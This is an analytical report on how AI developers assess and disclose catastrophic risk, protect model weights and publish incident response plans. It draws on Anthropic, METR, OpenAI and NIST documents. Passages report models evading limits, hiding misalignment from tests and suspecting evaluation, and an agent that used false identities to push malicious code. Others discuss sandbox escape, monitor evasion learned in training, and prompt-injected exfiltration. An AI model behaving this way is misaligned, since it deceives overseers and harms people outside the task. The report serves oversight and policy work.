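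There is a case for rating the risk in words, because nobody has the data to calculate the probability of a catastrophe that has never happened, and a made-up number would give false precision. But a company can measure escape rates and filter failures, so it should publish those numbers and explain how it used them to reach its rating.

### The line, and the people who draw it

Whether a residual risk is acceptable depends on the threshold used. The Code lets companies choose their own thresholds, and METR's template offers sample figures. In the template, a model reaches the cyber tier if it can solve, half the time, hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. It reaches the AI research tier if it can complete, half the time, machine-learning projects that take experts at least eight hours, or if it more than doubles researchers' speed.

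Small differences in how a threshold is worded can matter. For Opus 5.5, Anthropic reports that it does not see "a sustained AI-attributable 2× acceleration in the pace of development". METR's sample threshold instead concerns researchers' work. Researchers might write code twice as fast while the company's overall progress, which also depends on computing power, speeds up much less. The company could then cross METR's threshold well before one like Anthropic's.

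Companies also change their thresholds. The August Risk Report includes changes since the previous report to Anthropic's thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. Listing these changes next to the results is useful because readers comparing "not reached" in February with "not reached" in August need to check that both refer to the same threshold.

A published risk assessment should also say who decided that the risk was acceptable. Under the Code, the company describes how it decided to proceed and how outside advice informed that decision. In METR's template, the head of research or of product is responsible for the risk, and a manager who doesn't run those businesses monitors it. Internal auditors check the process, and a board committee oversees everyone. If a company publishes none of this, readers can't tell whether the person who approved the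 release also had a launch deadline to meet. Job titles, the date of the decision and a note of any formal objection would be enough, and the company wouldn't need to name junior staff.

### What would change the conclusion, and who checked it

The Code also requires a company to list reasonably foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold. This may be the most useful item on the list, but it is easy to write too vaguely. For example, "We will reassess if circumstances change" doesn't commit the company to anything. METR's template gives more specific triggers for an update, such as new tools for the model, a serious incident or near miss, or evidence that the company's tests don't predict behaviour outside the laboratory.

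In the sandbox example, the developer could write that it will stop the exercises and reassess after a single escape, or before it gives the agent a tool with network access. Outsiders could check both conditions. With such a condition in place, readers would know when to expect a revision like Anthropic's move from "very low" to "low", and could ask questions if it never came.

The last part of the assessment covers independent evaluation. The Code has companies include or link to all available reports from independent evaluators and explain how they chose the evaluators, or justify not using any. Readers also need to know the evaluators' time, access and funding, the scope of their work, and who could edit their reports.

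Some outsiders test the model, while others check the company's argument, as METR did for Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists the nonpublic material METR saw: five passages that Anthropic had redacted, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR also tried to mark where its conclusions relied on this material, so that readers know which conclusions they have to take on METR's word.

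A trusted outsider can also judge the redactions. For the 2025 pilot report, Anthropic gave all the redacted text to METR and to an internal stress-testing team, and asked both whether the cuts were appropriate. Anthropic's *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework* supports a rule like the one in SB 53, under which developers identify and justify their redactions. This is a small burden, and it keeps readers from mistaking missing text for a finding of no problems.

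The choice of reviewer also matters. Since April 2026, Anthropic has let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the company's board, request external reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers the company selects. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also has rules on when reviewers get access and what their reviews contain. Anthropic still makes the first choice, but the trust has a chance to reject a reviewer who seems too friendly to the company.

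### Reading the system card for Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic's system card for Opus 5.5, published on 22 September 2026, names the earlier models used for comparison and reaches a conclusion on each of the main catastrophic risks. The support for these conclusions varies.

Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as able to help make known biological and chemical weapons (a level it calls CB-1) but not new ones (CB-2). It applies the same extra biological safeguards as it did for Fable 5.1. To support the CB-2 judgement, it reports that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 across its evaluations, and did not improve on several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying in Mythos 5.1. This comparison is reasonable if Anthropic was right about Mythos 5.1, but any error there carries over to Opus 5.5 and to every later model compared in the same way. Readers also have to trust Anthropic's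 view that these weaknesses would stop a determined weapons maker.

Anthropic had already used comparison in this way for Opus 5, the previous model in the line. In *Claude Opus 5*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews these documents at length, accepted that logic for the dangerous thresholds, but complained that Opus 5 had maxed out the autonomy tests and that Anthropic was now going on "vibes". A test that every new model passes can't show how much more dangerous the next one is, so the company has to rely more on its own judgement.

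On automated AI research, the card puts Opus 5.5 at or slightly above Mythos 5.1 but far from able to replace Anthropic's researchers. The company relies partly on internal measures of its own pace, which outsiders can't reproduce. It adds that external testing produced findings consistent with its conclusion. METR (2026), which did some of that testing, describes its limits plainly in its summary:

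- METR worked under an unpaid agreement and had access to the model through an API for ten business days.
- It used five tasks for its capability tests.
- It looked at whether Opus 5.5 would dramatically speed up Anthropic's AI research, and whether AI had already done so while the company was developing the model.
- It wrote the first draft of its summary, which Anthropic could then review and edit, and METR approved the final text.
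- It did not try to verify that Anthropic had complied with any particular threshold, and it did not assess the model's alignment.

So "consistent with" is accurate, but it doesn't mean METR certified that Opus 5.5 is below Anthropic's threshold. The outside check is modest, but it is one of the better documented parts of the assessment because METR explained how it worked.

On misalignment, the card refers readers to the August Risk Report for the argument behind "low". Anthropic usefully breaks the report's argument into numbered claims, so a critic can attack one without rebutting the whole document. One claim is that severe hidden misalignment across all of a model's behaviour is "very unlikely". Four narrower claims support it, and each describes the problem only as "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

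Several weaker pieces of evidence can add up to a stronger conclusion, but only if they could fail separately. One of the four claims draws on experience with earlier Anthropic models and another on the company's alignment tests. If models can hide misalignment from those tests, the earlier models may have hidden it too, and both claims would be wrong for the same reason. Anthropic lists a similar limitation, that models may notice tests more often than it believes. The report also includes Claude's review of the assessment, which might catch errors of logic but can't be an independent check on whether Claude is trustworthy.

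The newest data on misalignment come from an automated behavioural audit, in which Anthropic observes the model in simulated scenarios. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) calls the audit the company's most comprehensive alignment test and reports that Opus 5.5 did better on it than any earlier model. According to Exame, Opus 5.5 tried to get around its limits about 85% less often than Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 across nearly 2,000 scenarios. Mynavi News' *Anthropic「Claude Opus 5.5」発表、Fable 5.1並みの性能 運用コストはOpus 5比40%減* (2026) says the attempts Anthropic found were minor and the model reported them itself.

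This is encouraging, but how many attempts remain after an 85% fall depends on the starting rate. Across 2,000 scenarios, the same fall would cut 200 attempts to 30, or 20 to three. Neither article gives the starting rate, so readers would need to look for it in the card. The company also concedes that Opus 5.5 often seems to suspect that it is in a test, which makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict, and that catching every flaw before release is an unsolved problem.

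The card's results for everyday misuse include some unfavorable ones. Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models Anthropic tested as agents without production safeguards. In longer conversations, it did better than Opus 5 on biological weapons but worse on tracking people and on influence operations. A company that was only advertising would have left out the unfavorable results, which customers can act on. For example, a ministry worried about surveillance might add its own checks on requests to track people.

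For cyberattacks, Anthropic reports that it has no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak and no indication that the model can develop new offensive techniques. The strength of these claims depends on how much work went into looking for such evidence.

Readers also have to trust that a company has not left out important information. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz called the August report a moderately positive update "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it". He was at first sceptical of these reports but changed his mind because Anthropic disclosed so much that it did not have to. That is some evidence of honesty, but outsiders can't verify it from the document alone. An outside reviewer with wide access could at least reduce the doubt.

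### Assessing release and assessing use inside the company

Before a release, assessors ask what outside users could do with a model and how it will behave when they use it. The company will know little about many of these users, so it relies on filters, identity checks and monitoring for abuse. When the company uses the model itself, it has fewer users and trusts most of them, but the model may have access to source code, training data and the company's security systems. The main worry is then what the model could do with that access, such as sabotage safety research, weaken the monitoring, or influence how the company trains the next model.

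Delaney notes in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that companies run their most capable models internally for weeks before releasing them to the public. An assessment that is only ready on release day may come after the riskiest weeks of internal use.

METR's template ties safeguards to stages of a model's development and use. For a model that could carry out sabotage, the company must have strong enough security before development to stop the model from copying itself outside the company. Before internal use, it must monitor the model's reasoning automatically, limit agents' permissions and require human approval for high-stakes decisions. Before release, it works with customers who plan to use the model in critical infrastructure or the military. METR also wants the company to announce that a model has reached this tier, even if it never releases the model. These measures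 are among METR's examples, and the Code doesn't prescribe them.

Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic has an internal model, Model 2, that appears to be more powerful than Mythos, its top line, and that the company does not plan to release. Anthropic would never have to write a system card for a model it doesn't release, but its Risk Reports can cover one because they come out every three to six months rather than with each launch. They cover the company's safeguards as well as the models' abilities. The August report includes Model 2, Anthropic's review before internal deployment, and a description of how it monitors internal use. Anthropic argues in the report that catastrophic harm from misalignment is more likely to come from its own use of its models than from customers' use.

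The state laws already require some assessment of internal use, but companies submit the summaries to the authorities in confidence. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, has proposed a common standard in *Risk Reporting for Developers’ Internal AI Model Use*, so that a company could write one report on internal use for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU code. The report would describe the safeguards and the residual risks. A common format would also help regulators compare companies.

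Outsiders have begun to look directly at how AI companies use their models internally. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models, read the models' reasoning and review non-public evidence for its first Frontier Risk Report, on agents that intentionally cause harm inside an AI company. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies could then approve which non-public evidence appeared in the public version, according to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. This condition probably helped METR get access, but it also let companies keep unfavorable evidence out of the public version.

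## How much can be published about security controls without helping attackers?

Many risk assessments depend on the developer's security. If a company considers a dangerous model safe to keep because thieves can't reach its weights, readers need some information about what stops the thieves, but thieves can read whatever the company publishes too.

### The case for secrecy and the case for publication

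The case for secrecy starts with the damage a single failure can do, because a company can't take back stolen model weights the way it can change a stolen password. RAND (2024), a US research organisation, reported in its study of weight security that at least one of the most capable models of its time, and arguably two, had already leaked irreversibly. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, whereas RAND cites an estimate that running a model someone else has trained costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words).

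An attacker first has to find out which machines hold the model weights, who can log in to them and what sets off an alarm. A company that publishes these details saves attackers part of that work. Its customers gain little from them, since a hospital that uses the model, for example, can't fix the company's firewall.

The case for publication goes back to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who argued in 1883 that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy captures everything except the key. Cryptographers still publish their methods, let rivals try to break them, and keep only the key secret. On this view, a defence that fails once somebody describes it was already weak, because attackers can also learn about it by probing the system or paying an employee.

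Outsiders also can't trust security measures they can't examine. RAND accepts that companies hold information they cannot responsibly share, but warns that one security team's idiosyncratic view could have consequences far beyond its own organisation. Policymakers therefore need to understand how a company's measures translate into actual security. Some companies may also stay silent for bad reasons. Swire, a law professor who had been the Clinton administration's chief adviser on privacy, argued in *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (2001) that companies with monopoly power are likely to hide more about their systems than is good for society.

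### Which secrets last

Swire's answer to the dispute depends on how much attackers learn from each attempt. A hidden pit catches the first trespasser, but then word gets around and the others avoid it, whereas a hidden camera can film a hundred trespassers without any of them noticing. Many software defences are like the pit, because attackers can easily test the same firewall or program repeatedly and tell each other what they found. Surveillance is like the camera, and *Swire on Disclosure* (Shostack + Friends Blog, 2004) notes that Swire thinks secrecy helps the defender a great deal there.

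Developers protect model weights with both hard limits and alarms. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model's weights take up 2 terabytes and the company's equipment lets no more than 1 gigabyte a day leave the machines that hold them. A thief who knows the limit still needs 2,000 days, so the company loses little by publishing it. Now suppose the company has no such limit and instead sounds an alarm when 50 gigabytes leave in a day. A thief who knows the threshold can take 49 gigabytes a day and finish in 41 days without setting off the alarm, so the company should keep the threshold secret.

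In a 2004 article, Swire turned the idea into a grid based on how much disclosure would help attackers and how much it would help defenders. Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* summarises the four cases. The table adds examples from AI development.

| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain: staff use multi-factor authentication | Open source: the encryption method that protects the weights |
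| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military: a map of the training network | Information sharing: an unfixed flaw in software that several developers use |

For controls that protect model weights, the argument for publication is strongest where many people can probe a control or many organisations use it. Anyone with an account can test a model's public interface, so its design won't stay secret for long. The argument for secrecy is strongest inside the company's own network, where an outside attacker may get few chances but needs only one to succeed. Secrecy does little there against employees who already know the layout.

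Aitel (2004), of the security firm Immunity, objected to Swire's comparison with physical security because people notice when someone steals their chair but may not know when someone has hacked them. This matters for weights because a thief can copy them and leave the original in place. A company may keep relying on a secret that an intruder learned a year ago, so it has to test its defences as if attackers already knew the design.

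### What to state and what to withhold

Supporters of disclosure don't want companies to publish everything, as Byrden (2004), in *more on A Model for when Disclosure Helps Security*, pointed out in reply to Swire. A developer can usually state the following without giving attackers much:

- the assets it protects, such as unreleased weights, training data and customer data
- the class of attacker its defences are meant to stop
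- the security standard it uses, and which version
- the scope and dates of outside tests, and who did them
- the number and severity of open findings, meaning weaknesses that testers reported and the company hasn't fixed
- known exceptions to its controls, and when each will end

Companies have the most reason to resist naming the class of attacker their controls can stop. A developer that admits it can stop criminals but not foreign intelligence services tells those services that they would probably succeed. Publishing this still seems worth the risk, because a well-funded intelligence service can find it out by trying, while customers and legislators can learn it only if the developer publishes it.

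A company that publishes its number of open findings tells attackers that its systems have weaknesses, which is true of every large system, but not where they are. The greater danger may be that managers who have to publish the number could press testers to test less or to call a serious flaw minor. Such pressure is easier to spot if the company also publishes how long the testers worked and what they covered.

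A company should withhold network layouts, detection rules, where it stores copies of the weights, and the names of staff who can approve access to them. It should also temporarily withhold the technical details of unfixed flaws. SecurityWeek describes coordinated disclosure as the preferred path, in which the people concerned handle the flaw privately and a public announcement follows after a set period. It also reports that copycat versions of Mirai, malware that hijacks internet-connected devices, spread after its source code became public.

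### Two scales that companies could share

Words such as "strong" and "robust" mean little unless companies use them in the same way. RAND identified 38 distinct ways to steal weights, estimated which attackers could manage each one, and defined five security levels (SL) by the attackers that a system could probably stop:

- SL1: amateurs
- SL2: professional attackers who look for easy targets and put in moderate effort
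- SL3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders
- SL4: most standard operations by leading state hacking agencies
- SL5: most operations by the best of those agencies, even when the theft is a top priority for them

Each level is defined by the result it should achieve, and the higher levels are hard to test because most people who could mount the relevant attacks work for governments. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, which proposes requirements for AI data centres at the top level, defines SL5 as security that "could plausibly thwart" such operations. This wording is modest for the strongest category, but probably appropriate.

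The scale also covers only weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* proposes five separate levels for the research ideas behind a model, which a person can sometimes give away in a brief conversation. A company at SL3 for weights may be much worse at keeping its research secret.

The second scale comes from the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which earlier sections described. Signatories define a Security Goal, which names the attackers their defences must withstand. At a minimum, these include insiders, as well as criminal or other non-state groups comparable to ten experienced professionals who start with no access and spend several months and up to €1 million on the attack. The Code counts AI models among the possible insiders, since a model might try to copy its own weights or sabotage training.

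An appendix then lists what the defences should achieve, in five groups:

1. General security, such as preventing unauthorised network access and keeping software up to date.
2. Protection of unreleased weights, including a register of every device that holds a copy, and encryption in storage and in transit.
3. Control of the software and people that can use the weights, with a check of permissions at least every six months.
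4. Protection against insiders, including background checks and sandboxes around models.
5. Assurance, including outside security reviews, attack exercises and a team that responds to alerts.

The appendix names a measure for each objective, but a company can use a different measure if it achieves the same objective and the company justifies the change to the AI Office. The security commitment doesn't apply to a model weaker than one the public can already download.

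A company could publish its RAND level, which describes how strong an attacker its defences can stop, and a list of the Code's objectives for what those defences must do, each marked "met", "met another way" or "not yet met". Attackers would learn little from the list, since the objectives are public. Even the level alone would improve on most current statements. An early version of METR's sample framework commits its imaginary company to security "meeting at least RAND SL3 security goals", and an auditor could try to show that the company had not met them.

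### What ISO 27001 and SOC 2 attest

Companies more often point to ISO 27001 and SOC 2, which are older and apply to all kinds of business. ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. A company decides which parts of its business to include, assesses its own risks and chooses controls to address them. An outside certification body then audits the company's system against the standard. A certificate normally lasts three years, with smaller audits in between.

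The certificate shows that the company manages security in an orderly way within the scope it chose, but not that the controls would stop a particular attacker. That scope may leave out the machines on which the company trains its models, so readers should look for the scope statement.

In a SOC 2 report, an independent accounting firm assesses a company's controls against criteria from the AICPA, the American accountants' institute. For a Type I report, the accountants assess whether the controls are suitably designed on a given date. For a Type II report, they also test whether the controls worked over a period, often six to twelve months. For example, they might sample requests for server access and check that a manager approved each one. The report describes these tests and lists any exceptions they found.

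This is real evidence, and a buyer should ask for it. But the accountants check the controls the company described, and they don't normally try to steal anything. A company could have a clean Type II report and still be unable to stop a determined criminal group. Companies usually give the full report only to customers and others who agree to keep it confidential, so the public learns that a report exists but not what exceptions it contains.

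### OpenAI's security section, line by line

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is the company's compliance document for California and the EU. The security section of the May 2026 version is two pages long. The table goes through its statements in order.

| What OpenAI states | What a reader could check |
|---|---|
| Its security programme is aligned with ISO 27001 and three related standards, and SOC 2 Type II evaluations support it | Partly. A customer can ask for the documents, but the section gives no auditor, scope or dates |
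| The programme protects critical assets, including weights, training data and customer data | The assets are clear. Whether the audits cover all of them is not |
| It allocates resources by risk, promotes awareness and adapts its controls | Nothing. Almost any company could write this |
| Layered controls cover network, device and personnel risks, and access is "tightly managed" | Nothing, without a definition of "tightly" |
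| Independent assessments validate effectiveness | Nothing, without the assessor, the date and what the assessor tried |
| The approach ensures confidentiality, integrity and availability | Only a breach could settle this, by disproving it |
| OpenAI encrypts unreleased weights at rest and in transit, monitors them, logs access and uses multi-factor authentication and approval by several people. It controls and inspects hosting sites | An auditor could check each item, but a reader can't |
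| Only authorised staff have interface access to weights, under limits on the rate of access and regular reviews | An auditor could check this. "Regular" has no interval, and OpenAI says only that it "may" log the granting of access |
| It screens and trains staff, monitors for anomalies, and runs models in sandboxes with outbound connections restricted by default | An auditor could check this. "By default" suggests exceptions, which OpenAI doesn't list. An agent that escaped would be evidence against the claim |
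| It tests its controls, holds ISO 27001 certification, runs programmes for reporting vulnerabilities and has "27/7/365" incident response (presumably 24/7) | Anyone can look for the reporting programmes, and a customer can ask for the certificate. OpenAI gives no test results |

The lines about encryption and approvals are the most informative, and they give attackers almost no help. The biggest omission is which attackers the measures are meant to stop. OpenAI says its measures meet "the goals described above", but those goals are to protect its assets from unauthorised access by anyone, so a reader can't tell whether OpenAI aims at SL2 or SL4. The section also doesn't mention protecting weights while the model is running, which is one of the Code's objectives.

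Some of this may exist elsewhere. OpenAI says its list of measures is not exhaustive and describes the document as the public summary of the framework it maintains under the EU code. The AI Office may therefore know which attackers OpenAI has in mind, but customers and researchers can't tell from the public version.

OpenAI could make the line about independent assessments checkable without revealing much more. A better version might read as follows, with every detail invented:

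> From 2 February to 13 March 2026, an outside firm, which we name below, tried to copy the weights of our most capable unreleased model. Its five testers started with an ordinary researcher's account, and we asked them to act as the non-state attacker that the EU code defines. They copied no weights but reported 14 weaknesses: one critical, three high and ten lower. By 30 April we had fixed the critical one and two of the high ones, and we plan to fix the third high one by 30 June. The test did not cover our cloud provider's buildings or attacks by states. On one group of machines, a single manager can still approve access to weights, and we will end this exception by 30 September.

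A reader can see from this that the test was much weaker than the attack it was supposed to imitate. Five people working for six weeks put in 30 person-weeks, while the Code's ten professionals would put in about 130 over three months. The reader can also ask on 1 July whether the company fixed the third weakness. An attacker learns that a weakness and an exception exist, but not where they are. If the company thought even that revealed too much, it could publish the exception after closing it.

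### What readers should learn about a redaction

Even a well-written document will need redactions. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a developer to describe and justify each one and to keep the unredacted text for five years, so the Attorney General should be able to request the original in a later lawsuit. The act also allows redactions to protect US national security or to comply with federal or state law.

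Martinez (2025) notes that the right to redact covers only published documents. She adds that developers often hold other companies' proprietary information under non-disclosure agreements, which makes it harder to meet the law's disclosure duties without breaking a contract.

The EU code doesn't require companies to mark what they leave out of their public summaries, so a European reader may not know that something is missing. The AI Office sees the full documents, except for any redactions to the Model Report that national security law requires. In California, readers should at least see that there is a gap, but possibly no public official has read the missing text.

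California's rule also has a weakness, because a company has to explain a redaction only if it first wrote the sensitive sentence. A company that writes "access is tightly managed" from the start has nothing to redact or explain. OpenAI's security section contains no marked redactions.

For each passage it removes, a company should state the kind of material, its approximate length and the legal ground for removing it. It should separate security reasons from commercial ones, because a company that cites "security" may really be worried about its rivals. Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons* summarises a later article in which Swire treats the two kinds of reason as largely independent. Readers also need to know whether the missing text would make the company's conclusion look weaker, who outside the company has read it, and when the company will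 reconsider the cut.

A notice explaining what was removed can be short, as in this invented example: "We removed two paragraphs (about 180 words) on how we detect large data transfers, for cybersecurity reasons. They describe no known failure. Our outside reviewer has read them and agrees with the removal. We will reconsider it in June 2027." The reviewer's check is important because a company that wants to hide a failure can also claim there was none.

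## What should a published incident response plan contain?

A company writes an incident response plan so that its staff know what to do when security controls fail. AI developers can build on the plans other companies have long had for dealing with hackers.

### The ordinary cybersecurity plan

NIST first published SP 800-61, its guidance on handling computer incidents, in 2004. The current version is SP 800-61r3, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025). It follows US law in defining an incident as an event that, without lawful authority, endangers the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or a computer system, or that breaks a law or the organisation's security policies. An imminent threat of either also counts.

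Suppose monitoring software at a hospital notices one night that a server has started encrypting its own files, which is a sign of ransomware. Under an ordinary plan, the response would go roughly like this:

1. An analyst compares the alert with written criteria and declares an incident.
2. Someone takes charge and judges how urgent it is from the importance of the server, the data on it and how easily staff can restore it. The team deals with the most urgent incidents first, whatever order they arrived in.
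3. The team contains the incident by cutting the server off from the network, and checks whether the attacker has reached other machines.
4. It removes the malware, disables any stolen accounts and fixes the flaw that let the attacker in.
5. It checks the backups for tampering, restores the files and watches the server for further trouble.
6. The person in charge declares the incident over, again using written criteria, and writes a report on what happened.

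Throughout an incident, the team keeps logs and notifies everyone it must by law or contract. The plan has to settle hard choices in advance, such as whether to let an attacker continue inside a closed-off copy of the network. The team may learn more that way, but the attacker has more time to do damage. Nelson and colleagues advise talking to lawyers before trying this.

The 2012 version of the guidance treated response as a separate team's job, since incidents were fairly rare and the team usually finished within a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months, so the 2025 version makes response part of an organisation's everyday risk management and recommends that teams share lessons as soon as they learn them. It leaves out detailed instructions because they change too quickly for a fixed document.

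Two of their recommendations matter a good deal for AI companies. An organisation's policy should state who has the authority to disconnect or shut down equipment, and outsiders should have a way to report incidents. One of their examples is a caller who claims that one of the organisation's systems is attacking the caller's own.

### Where AI strains the plan

In the hospital example, a person attacks a computer. Early work on AI incidents kept that assumption. SecurityWeek reports that CISA brought together more than 50 experts for an exercise on incidents that endangered an AI system, other systems it had enabled or created, or the information on them. Similarly, all seven sample incidents in SP 800-61r3 involve an attacker. An agent that breaks its operator's security policies might fit the wording of the definition, but a response team trained on those examples would look for an intruder.

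An AI incident may involve no intruder. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* gives the example of a purchasing agent that is allowed to compare offers but not to place an order. If it places one, it may use a valid account and a tool it is allowed to use for other things. Participants in NIST's May 2026 workshop warned that ordinary monitoring of networks, devices and accounts can miss unauthorised actions by agents, according to ExecutiveGov.

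AI incidents are also hard to reproduce, because a model can behave differently when staff give it the same task again. As in the sandbox example, a few clean trials prove little. If an agent breaks its limits in 2% of runs, ten reruns would all stay within them about 82% of the time. Records from the original run are therefore much more useful than attempts to repeat it, and a company that deletes its logs after a week may never find out what happened.

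Agents also act quickly and in several places at once. Cutting off one machine may not stop an agent that holds passwords for a dozen online services, so responders may have to cancel its access to each one, and they may have little time to identify them. Saul (2026), who runs a response team for customers of Amazon's cloud business, told the workshop that companies should list their agents' accounts and keys beforehand. They should also work out what they can isolate without breaking their own services, and what the consequences of doing nothing would be.

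NIST Internal Report 8621, on the workshop, concluded that traditional response cycles "may fracture or be incomplete" when applied to AI, as quoted by MeriTalk. NIST plans to update SP 800-61, and *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, 2026) described some of the roles AI can play, such as an attacker's target or a tool for writing more convincing phishing messages. NIST also plans related guidance on incidents involving training data, agents and the AI supply chain, and may revise its advice on keeping logs. This work follows the White House's AI Action Plan, which called for adding AI to existing response doctrine instead of building a separate system, as Raunak and Cihon (2026) recalled at the workshop in *AI Incident Management*.

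### The ten practices of October 2026

NIST, the National Security Agency and CISA published ten AI incident response practices on 16 October 2026. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that they drew on SP 800-61r3 and on the experience of NIST's AI centre in running secure tests of frontier models. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, rather than, for example, a hospital using a chatbot, but the agencies say that they may also apply to deployers. CISA singled out unreleased agents "with reduced safeguards", as The Vanguard USA reports.

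The agencies' definition of a control incident requires the agent's actions to be "significant", but the limits they breach can be "explicit or implicit". An agent that phones the police can therefore cause a control incident even if its operator never thought to forbid it. A near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. A plausible example is an agent that tries to email an outside company but is blocked by a filter.

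The definition doesn't depend on harm. In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, an agent used false identities to press the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. The maintainer refused and nobody was harmed, but the agent had acted on a real person outside the exercise, so "near miss" seems too mild. The word "significant" leaves room for argument, so a company's plan has to define it.

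National Law Review summarises the ten practices, which follow an incident from preparation to reporting:

1. Prepare: limit what agents can reach, and make it possible to stop them quickly.
2. Prepare: get staff ready, with severity scores, drills, a channel for outside reports and independent auditors. Senior leaders must also be satisfied with the risk before a run starts.
3. Detect: define what each agent may do and watch for anything else.
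4. Detect: test the monitoring and keep agents from interfering with it.
5. Respond: collect, keep and analyse evidence.
6. Respond: stop the unwanted activity and pause similar agents.
7. Recover: verify and strengthen containment before agents resume work.
8. Report: tell affected parties.
9. Report: notify the government where the law requires it, and share control incidents and near misses voluntarily.
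10. Report: share details with the public where appropriate.

Much of this would look familiar to the hospital's security team, but some practices deal with problems that ransomware doesn't cause. For the fifth, the agencies want operators to preserve the model's weights and intermediate versions, the environment it ran in, and the actions that the controls rejected. Humans should verify the key facts, and models from a different family should cross-check them. A model from the same family as the one that caused the incident might share its faults, so the related model's account would be weak evidence.

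For the seventh, the agencies suggest replaying the incident against the strengthened controls. This also avoids the need to reproduce the behaviour, because staff can feed the agent's recorded actions to the new monitor.

The agencies also recommend "training-safe recovery" after incidents that happen during a model's training. Suppose engineers respond by penalising the model whenever a monitor catches it sending unauthorised messages. The model might learn to stop sending them, or it might learn to send them in ways the monitor doesn't catch. In either case, the monitor would catch fewer messages, so the penalty would appear to have worked. Recovery should therefore avoid both reinforcing the original behaviour and making later misconduct harder to detect.

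The practices leave many specifics to each company. For example, the agencies want operators to share details with the public "as early as feasible", which a company could interpret as two days or two months.

### Why obeying an attacker doesn't count

The agencies would count it as a control incident if an agent emailed a customer list to an outsider because it decided by itself that this would help it finish its task. They would not if the agent sent the email because an attacker had hidden that order in a web page, since they count hidden orders as instructions. They also exclude actions that come from a backdoor deliberately planted in a model.

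The distinction makes sense because the two events probably need different repairs. After the attack, responders have to find the hidden instruction, stop other agents from reading it and look for the attacker. Existing cybersecurity practice covers most of this. After the unprompted email, they have to examine the model's training and instructions, and check other copies of the model that may do the same thing. Separate categories also make it possible to count how often models break their limits without an attacker's involvement. A combined count would rise and fall with attacker activity.

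Parnes, an executive at a security company, considers the exclusion a blind spot for companies that might become victims. Whether the agent had orders doesn't matter much to the people on the customer list. The exclusion is also a little generous to the developer, since a model that follows commands from any web page it reads has a weakness that its developer should fix.

Both points are reasonable, but they bear more on how a company should use the definition than on whether it should have one. Someone answering an alert in the middle of the night won't know whether the agent had hidden orders. A company's plan should therefore start with what the agent did, such as contacting an outsider without permission, and leave the cause until the agent has stopped. The company can classify the event as a control incident, a cybersecurity incident or both when it reports to the government.

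### The internal plan and the public version

A company can publish much of its incident response plan, but it should withhold details that would help attackers and any measure that works only if AI agents don't know about it. Agents can read public web pages, and developers may train later models on the same text.

| Subject | Internal plan | Public version |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as an incident | Detailed criteria, with many worked examples | The full definitions of incident and near miss, with an example of each |
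| Severity levels | Scoring method and alert thresholds | What each level means and what response it triggers |
| Who may order a shutdown | Names, phone numbers, deputies and technical steps | The roles with this power, and whether they need approval |
| What evidence the company keeps | Where the records are, who can open them and how staff protect them | The kinds of record, and the shortest time the company keeps them |
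| Whom the company notifies, and by when | Contact lists, draft messages and legal advice for each country | Each group it notifies, the deadline for each, and when the clock starts |
| Conditions for restarting | Test procedures and their results | What staff must verify, and which role signs off |
| Rehearsals | Scenarios and full findings | How often they happen, the date and scope of the last one, and whether staff met the deadlines |
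| Contact for outsiders | Rota of the staff who answer | An address and phone number that someone watches day and night, and how soon to expect a reply |

The definition of an incident needs the most care, because everything else in the plan depends on it. It needs a much lower threshold than California's legal definition of a critical safety incident, which mostly covers death, injury or a catastrophic risk, according to the summary by Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). The legal threshold is sensible for deciding when a company must report to the state within 15 days, but staff should act well before anyone dies.

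A published plan should state who can order a shutdown, a detail that is easy to overlook. An opinion piece, FedScoop's *Can government and industry prove they’re ready for a cyberattack?*, describes a hypothetical exercise in which the security team detects a stolen account but the analyst doesn't know who can approve disabling it, so the attacker is still inside even though the technology worked. This problem may be worse for AI developers, since stopping a large training run can be expensive and the person on call at night is unlikely to be senior. A public commitment that this person can stop an agent without asking also protects them from blame if the alert turns out to be false.

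Companies find such gaps through rehearsals. According to the same piece, one team may count an alert as a successful test while another also expects staff to investigate and contain the threat. A company that writes "we conduct regular exercises" could mean either. It would be more useful to publish that staff rehearsed an agent contacting outsiders on a certain date, stopped it after 25 minutes against a target of 30, and did not test what would happen if the monitoring failed.

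Keeping evidence can conflict with privacy. If the agent was working on patient notes, its transcripts may contain them, and the hospital will want to know how long the developer stores those transcripts and who reads them. The National Law Review article advises companies to reconcile the agencies' advice on evidence with their deletion schedules and privacy duties before an incident. It also suggests having a lawyer direct investigations where appropriate, so that legal privilege protects the findings. That may be good advice for the company, but it could keep the findings from the people affected. A public plan should therefore commit the company to publishing the basic facts even if its lawyers keep the full investigation confidential.

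### One night under two plans

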